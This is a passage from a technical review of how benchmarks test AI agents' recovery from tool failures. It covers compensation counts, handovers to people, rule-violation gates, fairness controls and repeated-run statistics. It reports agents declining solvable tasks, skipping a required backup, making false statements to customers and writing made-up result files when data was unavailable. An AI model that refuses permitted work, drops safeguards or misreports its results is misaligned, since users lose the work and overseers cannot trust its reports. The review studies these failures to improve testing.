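RAC did best overall, but no system completed the group booking with GPT-5.4, the stronger model. Perera and colleagues suspect that hallucinations caused the stronger model's worse results, but with three runs per task, the fall from two successes to none could easily be chance. GPT-5.4 is no longer a leading model, and current ones might do better.

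P13 was a weak test of cleaning up. RAC passed all three runs with Gemini without reversing anything, so the task seems to have tested mainly whether a system could stop gracefully. Only P14 clearly required undoing earlier work.

RAC also did far more cancelling in P14 than the task required, averaging 15 compensations per run with Gemini when two would have been enough. The agent may have restarted the bookings after each rollback. A check of the final state would not detect the extra cancellations, but real travellers could have paid a fee for each one.

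### SagaLLM and needless compensation

SagaLLM is named after the sagas described earlier. As Perera and colleagues describe it, a language model writes a plan for the whole task and improves it until it meets the requirements. A human approves the plan, and a model turns it into a program that pairs each step with a compensation. If a step fails, the program undoes the completed steps in reverse order, and SagaLLM can then write a new plan.

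This can work well if the plan is correct and nothing unexpected happens. But SagaLLM starts planning again when a disruption falls outside the plan, and it can also do so when its checking agent finds a fault in the plan or the program. Each time, it may undo work that was good.

On REALM-Bench's original task P6, SagaLLM averaged 137 compensations per run and took almost ten minutes, while RAC took 15 seconds. On P9, SagaLLM averaged 33 compensations and RAC made none. Both systems succeeded in all of these runs, so their success rates do not show the difference.

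The most extreme case was an extra run of P13 without the usual limits on planning rounds and tokens (the pieces of text a model processes). SagaLLM went through ten rounds of planning, used five million tokens and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it gave up. The ending was still acceptable, so a benchmark should also report the number of compensations next to the number the task required.

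### Does the prompt mention the failure?

REALM-Bench's original tasks describe each possible disruption in advance, so an agent can plan for it. The plain agent with Gemini passed all 15 runs of the five original tasks in the study but none of the nine runs of the added tasks, whose failures came without warning.

The added tasks are also harder in other ways, since two cannot be completed. P12 allows a closer comparison because it extends P11, an original scheduling task. The plain agent passed all three runs of P11 and none of P12. It passed all three runs of P12 with either model when its prompt included general advice on recovery. The ToolMaze results described earlier are stronger evidence that a warning matters, because they come from the same tasks and failures with and without one.

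A benchmark should run each failure both with and without a warning to the agent. Both runs test whether the agent can carry out a recovery, and leaving out the warning also tests whether it notices that one is needed. The runs without a warning are probably closer to everyday use, because developers can't list everything that might go wrong.

The prompt can also specify whether the agent may give up. In τ²-bench, the agent is instructed to transfer a customer to a human if it cannot handle the request. Perera and colleagues think this is partly why even the plain agent succeeded in over 80% of the airline and retail tasks. Without such an instruction, an agent has no way to determine whether the benchmark's designer would prefer a cancelled trip or a partly booked one.

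### How far to trust the RAC results

The comparison with SagaLLM is limited by the small number of runs and by changes to SagaLLM's code. Perera and colleagues could not get the published code to work and got no reply from the SagaLLM team, so they repaired the code using the published description, wrote a missing part and changed some of the prompts. They have released the modified code. Some of the needless replanning may come from their version and not from the original design.

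They also report conflicting results for RAC on P6 with Gemini. One table lists three successes out of three, and another lists one. Since they designed both RAC and the added tasks, the tasks may happen to suit RAC's approach.

Another limit is that RAC assumes a tool without a known compensation has no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this because stopping with an error instead would block many harmless calls, such as a command that prints text on the screen, which has no opposite and doesn't need one. All the systems in the tests had compensation tools, so the results show little about actions that nobody can undo. A fairer test would include some irreversible actions and check whether the agent reports them.

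### Scoring a handover to a person

An agent that cannot finish a task can escalate it, which means handing it over to a person. A benchmark that never rewards escalation encourages agents to guess, but rewarding it every time encourages them to escalate tasks they could have finished.

The τ²-bench results from Perera and colleagues show how much this choice matters. They counted a run as successful if the system either completed the task or declined it without leaving side effects. In the telecom tasks, this gave:

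| System | Successful runs (%) | Completed tasks (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain agent | 45 | 1 |
| SagaLLM | 100 | 2 |
| RAC | 99 | 99 |

SagaLLM and RAC look equally good in the first column, but SagaLLM completed almost nothing. RAC's results show that nearly all the tasks were solvable, so most of SagaLLM's refusals were unnecessary. RAC used more tokens, about 176,000 per task compared with 100,000 for SagaLLM.

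Agents may escalate to humans more often as problems accumulate. In *Finishing the Task Is Not Enough*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote plans for simulated healthcare tasks with increasingly serious disruptions. Their plans involved human help in 10 of 120 cases after a light disruption, 111 after a medium one and all 120 after a heavy one. After the heavy disruption, 88 of the plans depended on a human to complete the core of the task. Staff may have little time to spare during such disruptions, and an agent can finish its own task by creating extra work for them.

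A designer can decide how much a handover is worth by assigning points. Suppose the agent earns 1 point for completing the task and e points for a handover, and loses d points if it fails and leaves debris. Let p be the chance that carrying on will succeed, and assume that every failure leaves debris. Carrying on is then worth p − (1 − p)d on average, so a handover is the better choice when

p < (e + d) / (1 + d).

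If a handover is worth 0.3 points and debris carries no penalty, the agent should hand over only when its chance of success is below 30%. If the penalty for debris is 2 points, it should hand over when that chance is below about 77%. The right values depend on the task, because a stray calendar entry is much less serious than a stray payment. The benchmark's designers should publish these values, since they determine how cautious the best agent will be.

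The quality of the handover also matters. A person taking over the group booking needs to know that two flights are booked, what their references are and whether the third request might still go through. An agent that only writes "I was unable to complete your request" leaves them to find this out. The grader can check the message against the ledger and, when the agent could not safely finish the task, give full credit only if the handover is accurate.

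### Partial compensation

Suppose the agent cancels one of the two flights and then fails to cancel the other. Under a pass-or-fail score, it gets the same result as an agent that cancels neither. In P14, RAC failed one of its three runs with Gemini, but the score does not show how many bookings it left in place.

Counting the unwanted effects that remain is more informative. The agent that cancels one flight leaves one unwanted effect, while the agent that cancels neither leaves two. The count should be reported separately from the success rate, because undoing half the effects isn't always half as good as undoing all of them. If two friends will travel only together, cancelling one flight saves money but leaves the other ticket useless.

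It may also be better to undo only some of the work. If the third friend can take a train, the agent should keep the other two flights. RAC always rolls back everything, and Perera and colleagues leave more selective rollbacks for future research. Their P14 describes the three flights as unrelated, so the first two travellers might prefer to keep theirs. Whether the two remaining bookings are useful depends on what the travellers want, so the task has to specify it.

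General opinions about good recovery are a poor substitute for such a specification. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare plans for repairing damage that a computer agent had caused. People tended to prefer quick, narrowly targeted plans to more thorough ones, but they often disagreed. For 130 pairs of plans that two people judged independently, agreement was only 0.15 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

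A designer can avoid much of this disagreement by listing the acceptable endings before any agent runs. For the three friends, these might be three seats, no seats, or two seats and a train ticket. If cancelling costs money, the list should also set a limit on the fees.

### Detours that skip a safeguard

An agent sometimes reaches the goal and leaves tidy records, but only by skipping a step that protects against harm. Suppose it has to back up a customer file before editing it. The backup tool fails, so the agent edits the file anyway. The edit is correct, but if it had gone wrong, there would have been no copy to restore.

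Success rates can hide the fact that an agent dropped a required protection after a tool failed. In *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents still completed the task in 39 of the 50 runs in which they had done this.

Cao and colleagues propose a gate under which a run passes only if it meets the benchmark's usual standard and breaks none of a set of rules. They applied the gate to τ-bench without injecting failures. GPT-5 read each transcript and checked whether the agent had followed company policy, described the policy correctly, reported data correctly, done what it claimed to have done, respected the customer's wishes and answered every question.

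| Model | Retail, usual score (%) | Retail, with gate (%) | Airline, usual score (%) | Airline, with gate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 79 | 58 | 60 | 44 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 61 | 27 | 48 | 30 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 68 | 16 | 40 | 9 |

Depending on the model and the type of task, 27% to 78% of the successful runs broke at least one rule. Mistral had beaten Kimi on the retail tasks but fell behind once rule violations counted against a run.

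Many of the violations in these figures were false statements to the customer rather than skipped safeguards. The judge seems reasonably accurate, at least when it reports a problem. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes that it had rejected and agreed with about 94% to 95% of its verdicts for each model. This check doesn't show how many violations the judge missed.

A gate can also be too strict. The one in this study fails a run for any violation, whether it is a slightly wrong description of a refund rule or a forbidden refund. Cao and colleagues suggest weighting violations by risk. They also found a few τ-bench tasks with contradictory checks, in which a legitimate detour met the goal written in ordinary language but failed the database comparison because any change counted as a failure.

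For a test of recovery, the designer can limit the gate to safeguards the task requires, and check that each one is in place when the agent makes the write it protects. An agent that copies the customer file with a different tool before editing it should pass, because the copy gives the same protection. An agent that makes the copy after the edit should fail, even though both agents leave an edited file and a second file labelled "backup".

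## What makes a failure test fair to the agents compared?

Two agents can start with the same database and meet the same fault but still face different tests, because each agent chooses its own calls. An agent that looks up a reservation after changing it can find out that the change failed, but one that reports to the customer straight away cannot. If both then give the customer false information, a grader that scores only the result gives them the same score, even though only the first had evidence of the failure and overlooked it.

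### A reservation that never changed

*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem by injecting false information into τ-bench's shop and airline tasks. In one kind of task, the agent asks the airline's system to change a reservation. The test software blocks the change but returns the usual success message. The agent can detect the failure by looking up the reservation, which still has its old details.

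Suppose in one run the agent tells the customer that the flight has changed, and then looks up the reservation. In another run, the agent looks it up first, receives the old details and still tells the customer that the flight has changed. Both customers hear the same false statement, but only the second agent had evidence against it at the time.

The other three faults alter one detail in a tool's reply: the date of a return flight, the type of payment, or the option chosen for an ordered item. Each fault had 30 tasks. Five models ran in the same harness, with the same instructions, tools and simulated customer. A model attempted a faulty version only after solving the same task without the fault. This produced 1,191 runs, and the fault took effect in all but two.

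For the reservation fault, He and colleagues analysed 141 first attempts. They recorded when the unchanged reservation appeared in the text the agent could read, and when the agent first relied on the supposed change, for example by telling the customer about it.

| Model | Saw the contradiction before first use | Saw it only afterwards | Never saw it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29 | 0 | 0 |
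| DeepSeek Flash | 25 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2 | 20 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 | 6 | 20 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| All runs | 57 | 27 | 57 |
| Runs that relied on the false message | 17 | 27 | 57 |

The agents relied on the false message in 101 runs. The contradiction appeared in 44 of these runs, but in only 17 of them before the agent first used the message.

A false success message misled the agent in all 101 runs, but in only 17 of them did the agent rely on the message after seeing evidence against it. In another 27 the agent checked too late, and in the other 57 it never checked. We can't tell from these two groups whether the agent would have believed the evidence if it had seen it in time. The last two rows of the table suggest that it often would have, since agents that saw the contradiction in time avoided the mistake in 40 of 57 runs.

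DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra both relied on the false message in every run, so they get the same score. But DeepSeek V4 Pro never saw the contradiction, and Terra saw it in time only twice, so we can learn almost nothing from their scores about how either model handles conflicting evidence. Luna always checked in time and relied on the false message only once.

An agent may not deserve blame for failing to check that a change has gone through. According to the tool's documentation, a success message means that it has, and most people would trust such a message too. A benchmark's designer should decide in advance whether the task calls for a check.

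An agent's closing message can also be a misleading measure of recovery. By the end, 26 of the 27 agents that saw the evidence late had dropped the false claim, while 14 of the 17 that had seen it in time still maintained it. He and colleagues therefore distinguish between preventing an error, revising a false belief and repairing the damage. Correcting a statement to the customer is a revision, but it doesn't undo anything the agent did in the meantime.

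### How the test itself shapes the evidence

The evidence an agent sees depends partly on the interface. He and colleagues removed an interface cue that had led agents to look at the reservation again. In 115 matched pairs of runs, the number of runs in which the agent saw the contradiction in time fell from 54 to 0, and the number in which it relied on the false message rose from 76 to 115. A small change to a benchmark's interface can therefore make the same models look careful or careless.

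For two of the faults, the reply that contains the false detail also contains the evidence against it, so every agent has that evidence. In one, the altered reply dates the return flight before the outbound flight, and agents relied on the impossible date in all 149 runs. In the other, the reply gives a false payment type, and agents relied on it in 89 of 150 runs. These results are easier to interpret because differences in what the agents looked up can't explain them.

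A designer could give every agent the same evidence by starting each run just after the fault, with the same earlier calls and replies. This isolates how an agent interprets a failure, but does not test whether the agent would have checked for one. It makes sense to also run a version in which agents choose their own calls from the start, and to report the two separately. The second version needs a record of what each agent saw, because the same model can see different evidence on different attempts. In 11 of 89 sets of repeated runs with the same model and task, the runs differed in whether the evidence came in time, came late or never appeared.

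Automated judges can add a further bias. He et al. tested an existing tool for diagnosing agent failures, adapted to their task, on 120 runs that humans had reviewed. The tool detected 93% of the runs in which an agent relied on false information after seeing it contradicted, 90% when the contradiction came late, and only 9% when it never appeared. Such a judge would favour agents that never check their information, because their transcripts contain less evidence of their mistakes.

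### The same error, delivered differently

Even when two agents receive the same error, the way the harness presents it can change what they do next. Woo, Conde and Reviriego tested this in *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), using open-weight models and simple lookup tools, such as one for flight status. They used three kinds of error. After a temporary fault, the agent should repeat the call. After an error that names a wrong input, it should correct the input. After a refusal it cannot fix, it should stop and tell the user.

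The harness normally puts the error in the tool's reply. Woo and colleagues compared this with removing the failed call and its reply from the conversation and restating the call and its error in a note in the user's message. They tried both forms with and without a sentence of advice, such as one saying that a retry should work. Each percentage in the table comes from 60 conversations.

| Model and error | Error in tool reply (%) | Tool reply with advice (%) | Note to model (%) | Note with advice (%) |
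| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, temporary: repeats the call | 0 | 8 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, temporary: repeats the call | 33 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, temporary: repeats the call | 98 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3-8B, refusal: stops | 100 | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, refusal: stops | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, refusal: stops | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Llama 3.1 seems far better than Qwen3.6 at handling temporary faults when the error appears in the tool's reply, but the two are about equal when they are given a sentence of advice. The results for refusals suggest that Llama's high score on temporary faults may simply reflect a habit of repeating calls.

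Removing the failed call made Llama models do worse. In a second study, Llama 3.3 70B stopped after a refusal 95% of the time with the ordinary tool reply, but only 2% of the time when the harness removed the failed call and added the note with advice. When the harness kept the failed call and put the same note in a new user message, the model stopped every time. For most other models, keeping the failed call made little difference in these artificial conversations, and one did slightly worse.

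Woo and colleagues then built this last form into the software that runs the models. On ToolMaze's visible errors, the average pass rate rose by 14.2 percentage points for three small models and 10.5 for two larger ones. The change had no measurable effect on another benchmark, Loud/Quiet.

They also gave a coding agent six tasks that required data from a service that refused access. With the new form, two Qwen3 models reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without it, the 8B model reported the problem in 67% of runs and wrote a result file in 33%, while the 32B model did each in 50%. The models must have made up the results in those files, because the data was unavailable. The sample is small, but it suggests that a harness can make a model seem more or less honest.

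These models were fairly small, and the strongest current ones may depend less on how an error is presented to them. The tools in the first two studies were also read-only. Woo and colleagues point out that telling an agent that a retry should work would be dangerous after a payment times out.

The software that runs the model can also affect scores on tasks without faults. Llama 3.3 70B passed 82% of these tasks in ToolMaze when it ran in software that Woo and colleagues built, but only 24% in llama.cpp, a widely used alternative. Both used the same type of compressed model weights. If we had only the lower score, we might blame the model for what was largely a software problem.

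When comparing models, the harness should deliver every error in the same form. That form may suit some models better than others, so part of the test is worth repeating with a different one. When comparing complete products, each product should use its own form of error, because that is what customers will get, but the result then applies to the whole product rather than to the model alone.

### Can the agent recover once it knows what is wrong?

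An agent may fail because it misunderstands a fault or because it understands the fault but cannot work around it. In *Beyond Function Calling*, Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations with ToolBench-X, a set of 1,106 tasks. The tasks contain faults such as timeouts, renamed fields and conflicting sources, but all remain solvable.

After the first failed call, the 12 models tried the same tool again in 44% to 76% of runs. Frequent retrying was not associated with high scores. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, which solved 51% of tasks, and GPT-4o, which solved 36%, both retried often. A retry may fix a timeout, but it doesn't help if the tool has renamed a field.

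Tian and colleagues next tested five models on 200 tasks under four conditions: tools with faults, the same tools without faults, a short hint about the fault after a failed attempt, and ten extra rounds after a failed attempt with no hint. The faults lowered accuracy by roughly 35 to 50 percentage points. The hint raised it by 25.5 to 35.5 points, recovering about 60% to 80% of the loss. The extra rounds raised it by only 3.5 to 11.5 points.

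| Model | Accuracy with extra rounds (%) | Accuracy with a hint (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 52.0 | 84.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.5 | 77.5 |

In many of the failed runs, then, the models could do what was needed once they had the correct diagnosis. Tian and colleagues conclude that diagnosis is the main bottleneck. Woo and colleagues found something similar on ToolMaze. Software that was given the exact type of each fault, and attached the matching advice, scored 17 to 19 points higher than their own software, which had to infer the type from the error text.

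The size of the hint's effect is less certain, because the published instructions allow at most one retry per failed tool for agents without hints but set no such limit for agents with them. Some of the advantage of having a hint may therefore come from extra retries. A fairer version would give both groups the same limits and give the group without hints a message of similar length that contains no information about the fault.

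A hint can also provide information that no agent could have found. Telling an agent that a payment request is still in transit will prevent a duplicate, but an agent that sends a duplicate without the hint did not necessarily diagnose the situation badly. The designer should count a missed diagnosis against an agent only if its tools could have revealed the fault.

### What to hold equal

A comparison of agents needs at least these controls:

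- Every run of a task begins with the same records, permissions, instructions and simulated customer.
- The same fault strikes the same kind of call, and the error arrives in the same form.
- A log confirms that the fault fired and that its result reached the model.
- Every agent has the same tools, including those for checking and cancelling.
- Every agent has the same limits on calls, retries, waiting time and computing.
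- The log distinguishes retries by the model from retries by the harness.
- The designer has proved that the task has a legitimate way out, or that it has none.

Agents tested with the same fault settings can face different numbers of faults. In the study by Iannillo and colleagues, the same settings produced an average of 8.6 faults per run in one agent framework, 2.3 in LangChain and 1.8 in OpenAI's framework. An agent that makes more calls gives the test software more chances to inject a fault, so the study could not fully separate exposure to faults from skill in handling them.

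In 12% of the runs with fault injection switched on, no fault occurred. Excluding these runs increases the average drop in task completion from 60% to 67%. Both figures are worth publishing, because an agent might avoid a fault by choosing a better tool, or by never calling a tool and making up the answer.

Li avoids much of this problem by attaching each fault to a particular write, such as the second of its kind, so extra searches cannot trigger it. An agent that never makes that write will still miss the fault, which is why it matters to log the faults that fire. The test software in *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) keeps a separate record of every such fault, with its type and location.

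The log also has to record whether each fault reached the model. If a harness automatically resends a search after a timeout, the model may see only the successful second reply, in which case the fault did not test the model. He et al. count a fault as triggered only if the false information reaches the agent.

Some graders penalise harness retries by design. ToolMaze passes a run with a one-off fault only if the model itself calls the failed tool at least twice. A run therefore fails if the harness retries successfully without a second call from the model, and Woo and colleagues had to discard that comparison. The grader should check whether the task succeeded and use the log to identify which part of the system was responsible.

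A retry limit can decide the result no matter how good an agent's model is. In one version of the coding tasks, the data service rejects the first two requests and then works, so an agent limited to one retry cannot get the data. Limits also have to use the same units. Iannillo and colleagues allowed 40 rounds in one framework, 40 turns in another and 25 steps in the third, but these units don't correspond exactly. Counting tool calls, tokens and elapsed time would make the limits easier to compare.

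A fair test also gives every agent the same tools and permissions. Zhu and colleagues, who study how agents should proceed after an unclear tool result, argue that a new method must not be the only one with access to a reliable status query or a cancellation tool. They gave their planning method and three simpler methods the same information, actions, permissions and resources in 37 simulated situations. All four completed 28. The planning method saved a few simulated fees but used more computation. It might have seemed much better if the other methods had been unable to check whether a payment had gone through.

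### Proving that there is a way out

A designer may wrongly believe that an agent's tools allow it to recover from a fault. A successful run without the fault doesn't show that recovery is possible, because the fault may block the route that run used or hide evidence the agent needs.

For every case, He et al. require a recorded example in which a person or program starts just after the fault and reaches the contradicting evidence before the agent would first need to use the false information. The example can use only the agent's normal tools and permissions, and only names or reference numbers that the agent could have found. It doesn't have to complete the task, so it proves that the evidence was available in time but not that recovery was possible.

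Tian and colleagues go further by running a complete recovery route for each task. Of 1,250 candidate tasks, 1,142 passed this check, and they corrected or removed the rest. For a task with side effects, the route should also leave the records consistent, since reaching the answer by paying twice is not a legitimate recovery.

It is harder to prove that a task is impossible. A designer who finds no way to complete it may have missed one, so He and colleagues treat such cases as unresolved. Sometimes the rules of the simulation provide the proof, as when every suitable flight is full and no tool can free or add a seat. In a very small simulation, a program could also try every permitted sequence of calls up to the limit. If neither method works, the benchmark should not count the task as impossible, because an agent that keeps trying might be right.

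### When a system's authors build its test

The people who build a recovery system know which failures it handles well. If they also write the test, they may choose those failures without meaning to favour their own system. They also tend to know their own system better than a rival's and can spend more time tuning it.

Perera and colleagues are one example. They added tasks, partly rebuilt the rival system, and limited it to three planning rounds. Three of the four authors work at WSO2, a software company. Until others repeat the comparison, it is evidence that the software works on these tasks but not a reliable ranking.

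Zhu and colleagues propose reporting results for a rival's original code separately from results for someone else's reconstruction of it. If the original no longer runs, its developers could at least review the reconstruction and choose its settings.

Fairness depends on the order of the work too. Woo and colleagues also tested their own software, but they fixed its rules for recognising errors before looking at ToolMaze. The rules led to correct advice for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's visible errors, which suggests that nobody had adjusted them to fit the benchmark. The team also fixed its analysis plans before collecting the data, although only one plan has an independent date from a public registry.

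A stronger safeguard is to have someone with no stake in the result write hidden tasks after every team has submitted its final system. Teams could still propose failures they consider important, and everyone could see afterwards which team had proposed each one.

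## How many runs are needed, and when is a run over?

Even if a neutral party writes the tasks, an agent may pass a task in one run and fail it in another. On an expense reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office work in real business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in its first run and 0.10 in its third. A Gemini model scored 0.10 in its first run and 0.70 in its third. With one run per task, either model could have looked far better than the other.

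Models normally choose each token partly at random. At a "temperature" of zero, the model always picks the most likely token, but runs still differ because tiny rounding differences in the computation can change which token that is. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran 12 combinations of model, harness and temperature ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. For each combination, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and a temperature of zero did not reliably narrow the gap. In one task at temperature zero, two runs were identical for 93 tokens. Then the model planned to "search for" a piece of code in one run, which failed, and to "check" the source code in the other, which succeeded.

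An agent's first action after a timeout varies too, as repeated runs of the same world in LIMBO showed.

### Succeeding every time

With τ-bench, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the probability that k independent runs of the same task all succeed, averaged over the tasks. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on a task has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding eight times in a row.

An older measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. It suits problems where someone can try several solutions and keep the best. It is a poor measure for agents whose actions have persistent side effects, such as payments, because the effects of failed runs remain even when another run succeeds.

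To estimate pass^k for one task, run it n times and count the successes, c. The estimate is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The formula gives the share of those choices that contain only successes. With eight successes in ten runs, the estimate of pass^3 is 56/120, or 47%. Simply cubing the observed 80% gives 51%, which is too high on average, because a lucky streak raises the cube by more than an equally unlucky one lowers it. The formula needs at least k runs of each task, so three runs cannot give an estimate of pass^8.

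Evaluators should also calculate pass^k for each task before averaging. Suppose an agent always passes half of the tasks and always fails the other half. Its average success rate and its pass^8 are both 50%. If it had a 50% chance of passing each task, its average success rate would still be 50%, but its pass^8 would be only 0.4%.

Real agents fall in between. One agent tested by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 34.4% of tasks in an average run and 15.5% in all five runs. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have solved only 0.5% in all five. In 2024, GPT-4o solved about 61% of τ-bench's shop tasks in one run and about 25% in all eight, where equal difficulty would have given 2%. We therefore can't calculate pass^k from a published average.

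### What a perfect record proves

Suppose an agent recovers from a lost acknowledgement in three runs out of three. If its true success rate were 29%, this would still happen 2.5% of the time, since 0.29³ is about 0.025. The usual exact 95% interval therefore runs from 29% to 100%. (The Wilson method, another common choice, puts the lower end at 44%.) In general, after n successes and no failures, the lower end of the exact interval is 0.025^(1/n):

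| Successes in a row | Lowest success rate in the 95% interval |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | 29% |
| 5 | 48% |
| 10 | 69% |
| 20 | 83% |
| 100 | 96% |

This is why the three runs per task in the study by Perera and colleagues are such weak evidence. An agent needs 36 successes in a row to raise the lower end of the confidence interval above 90%, and 368 to raise it above 99%.

High success rates matter for agents that handle money, because small failure rates add up. An agent that handles a lost acknowledgement correctly 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of getting through 100 of them without a mistake.

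A large difference between two agents takes fewer runs to detect than a small one. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical variation, nine runs of the whole benchmark per agent are enough to detect a difference of two percentage points in most cases, while a difference of one point takes 36. But their benchmark has 500 tasks, and tests of recovery are usually much smaller. With 20 equally unpredictable tasks, the score would vary five times as much between runs, so nine runs would detect only a difference of about ten points.

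### Many runs of few tasks

Running an agent 20 times on each of ten tasks reveals less about it than running it once on each of 200 tasks. If the agent finds the right way to check a hotel booking in one run, it will probably do so in most of the other 19, and we learn little about how it would check a bank transfer.

Statisticians describe this with an effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would be equally informative:

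effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of runs and m is the number of runs per task. The correlation within a task, ρ, is 0 if the agent has the same chance of success on every task, and 1 if it always passes some tasks and always fails the rest. With ρ = 0.5, 10 tasks and 20 runs per task, the effective sample size is 200 / (1 + 19 × 0.5), or about 19.

The table compares four ways to allocate 200 runs. The last column gives the approximate 95% margin of error for an agent that succeeds 80% of the time.

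| Tasks | Runs per task | Effective sample size | Margin of error (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 20 | 19 | ±18 |
| 50 | 4 | 80 | ±9 |
| 100 | 2 | 133 | ±7 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | ±6 |

Running the same ten tasks more times would barely help, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 20, the number of tasks divided by ρ.

A ρ of 0.5 is realistic. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measured ρ on two benchmarks, mostly with 64 runs per question. It ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, which asks questions that require web searches and other tools, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which requires combining several documents. The paper treats a high ρ as a good sign because it means that an agent behaves consistently on each task, but a high ρ also means that repeating a task adds little information about other tasks. One of the formulas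 the paper recommends for confidence intervals treats every run as independent, which makes the intervals too narrow when ρ is high.

The calculation assumes that the tasks are a sample from a larger group. A company whose agent will only ever do those ten tasks can count all 200 runs, because it doesn't need to know how the agent does on other tasks.

A researcher can get a reasonable interval without knowing ρ. Sah and colleagues drew whole tasks at random, with replacement, and kept all the runs of each task they drew. They repeated this 10,000 times, recalculating the result each time. This method gave UndoBench such wide intervals, despite thousands of runs, because it has only 12 test workflows.

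Variants of a task count as repeats too. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) takes a failed run by a computer-using agent, replays it up to some point after the original mistake, and lets an agent take over. One failed run can provide up to six cases, which differ in how long after the mistake the agent takes over. Because these cases share a task and a mistake, six of them provide less evidence than six separate failures. The same is true of one booking task with failures at several moments, or the two members of a look-alike pair.

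Repeated grading has the same problem, because a judge that misreads an answer once will usually misread it again. According to *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same answer by the same language model were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings on one benchmark.

To estimate an average success rate, it is better to add tasks than runs per task, but pass^k needs at least k runs of each task. With 400 runs, a designer could run 100 tasks four times each, or 50 tasks eight times each if pass^8 matters more than a precise average.

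### Repetition and faults in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on GAIA's 165 validation tasks and the 26 airline tasks from the cleaned version of τ-bench. They ran each model five times on each task, at temperature zero where the model supported it. In further tests, they reworded the instructions, changed the format of the tools' replies, or injected faults.

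They measure an agent's consistency by averaging (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the share of a task's five runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed, 0.36 if four do and 0.04 if three do. It also scores 1 if all five fail, so readers need the success rate to interpret the average.

Consistency was low for all the models. Overall reliability, which combines consistency, robustness and the accuracy of the agents' confidence, improved only slightly over two years, even though success rates rose a lot. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. Agents tended to use the same kinds of action in each run, but in a different order.

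The results for faults look much better. Rabanser and colleagues divide an agent's success rate with faults by its rate without them, and most models scored close to the maximum of 1. They conclude that models handle technical failures gracefully.

The way they injected faults makes this conclusion doubtful. They selected each tool call for a fault with a probability of 0.2, which sounds like a severe test. But according to their pseudocode, the test software then makes up to three attempts to recover by itself, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. The agent sees an error only if all three fail, so the share of calls that return one is

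0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

or about 2%. In a run with ten tool calls, there is an 81% chance that the agent sees no fault at all. An agent that could not recover from anything might therefore still get a high score.

The calls that return an error never run, so resending them is always safe. GAIA also scores only the answers. The study is good evidence that agents are inconsistent under ordinary conditions, but it provides little evidence about whether they recover from faults and none about duplicates after a lost acknowledgement. It measures consistency only in runs without faults, so it doesn't show whether an agent that recovers once will do so again.

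### Repetition and faults in ReliabilityBench

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) does repeat runs under faults. Its main test has 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. It combines three levels of rewording with two levels of faults, either none or faults on roughly 15% to 20% of tool calls. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o ran each task twice under every combination in each of two agent designs. ReAct alternates between reasoning and acting, and Reflexion adds a step where the model reflects on its failures. Another 320 runs compared types of fault, bringing the total to 1,280.

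Gemini succeeded in both runs on 96.9% of tasks under normal conditions and on 84.0% with faults and the strongest rewording. Faults lowered the score by 7.5 percentage points for ReAct and 10 for Reflexion. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults and Reflexion from 35 of 52.

Gupta concludes that simpler agents cope better with stress, which may be right, but the evidence is thin. The difference in recovery between the two designs could easily be chance, even if we treat every fault as independent. Each design had only 40 runs per model in each combination of conditions, so one run changes the success rate by 2.5 percentage points, which is also the difference between the two designs' drops. Gupta's ranking of fault types has the same problem. Agents succeeded in 79 of 80 runs with only timeouts and in 75 of 80 with only rate limits.

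ReliabilityBench cannot show whether retries cause duplicates. When it injects a timeout, the test software returns an error without running the call. Some other faults let the call run and then alter the reply, so an agent might receive a garbled confirmation of a real booking. But the travel check looks up the reservation by flight number and confirms only the passenger and status. If the agent books the same flight again, there is no second record for the check to find.

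Two runs are also very few for measuring consistency, and Gupta acknowledges that four or eight would probably show a steeper decline. Measuring consistency is still useful, because an agent that recovers from a lost payment confirmation half the time poses a different risk from one that always recovers from half of the possible faults.

Repeated runs can measure this only if the same fault occurs in each one. Suppose each run has a 50% chance of a fault, and an agent succeeds in every run without a fault and in 60% of runs with one. Its success rate is 80%, and its pass^4 is 41%. If the fault occurs in every run, its pass^4 is 13%. The 41% mostly reflects how often the agent happened to avoid the fault.

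### When is a result final?

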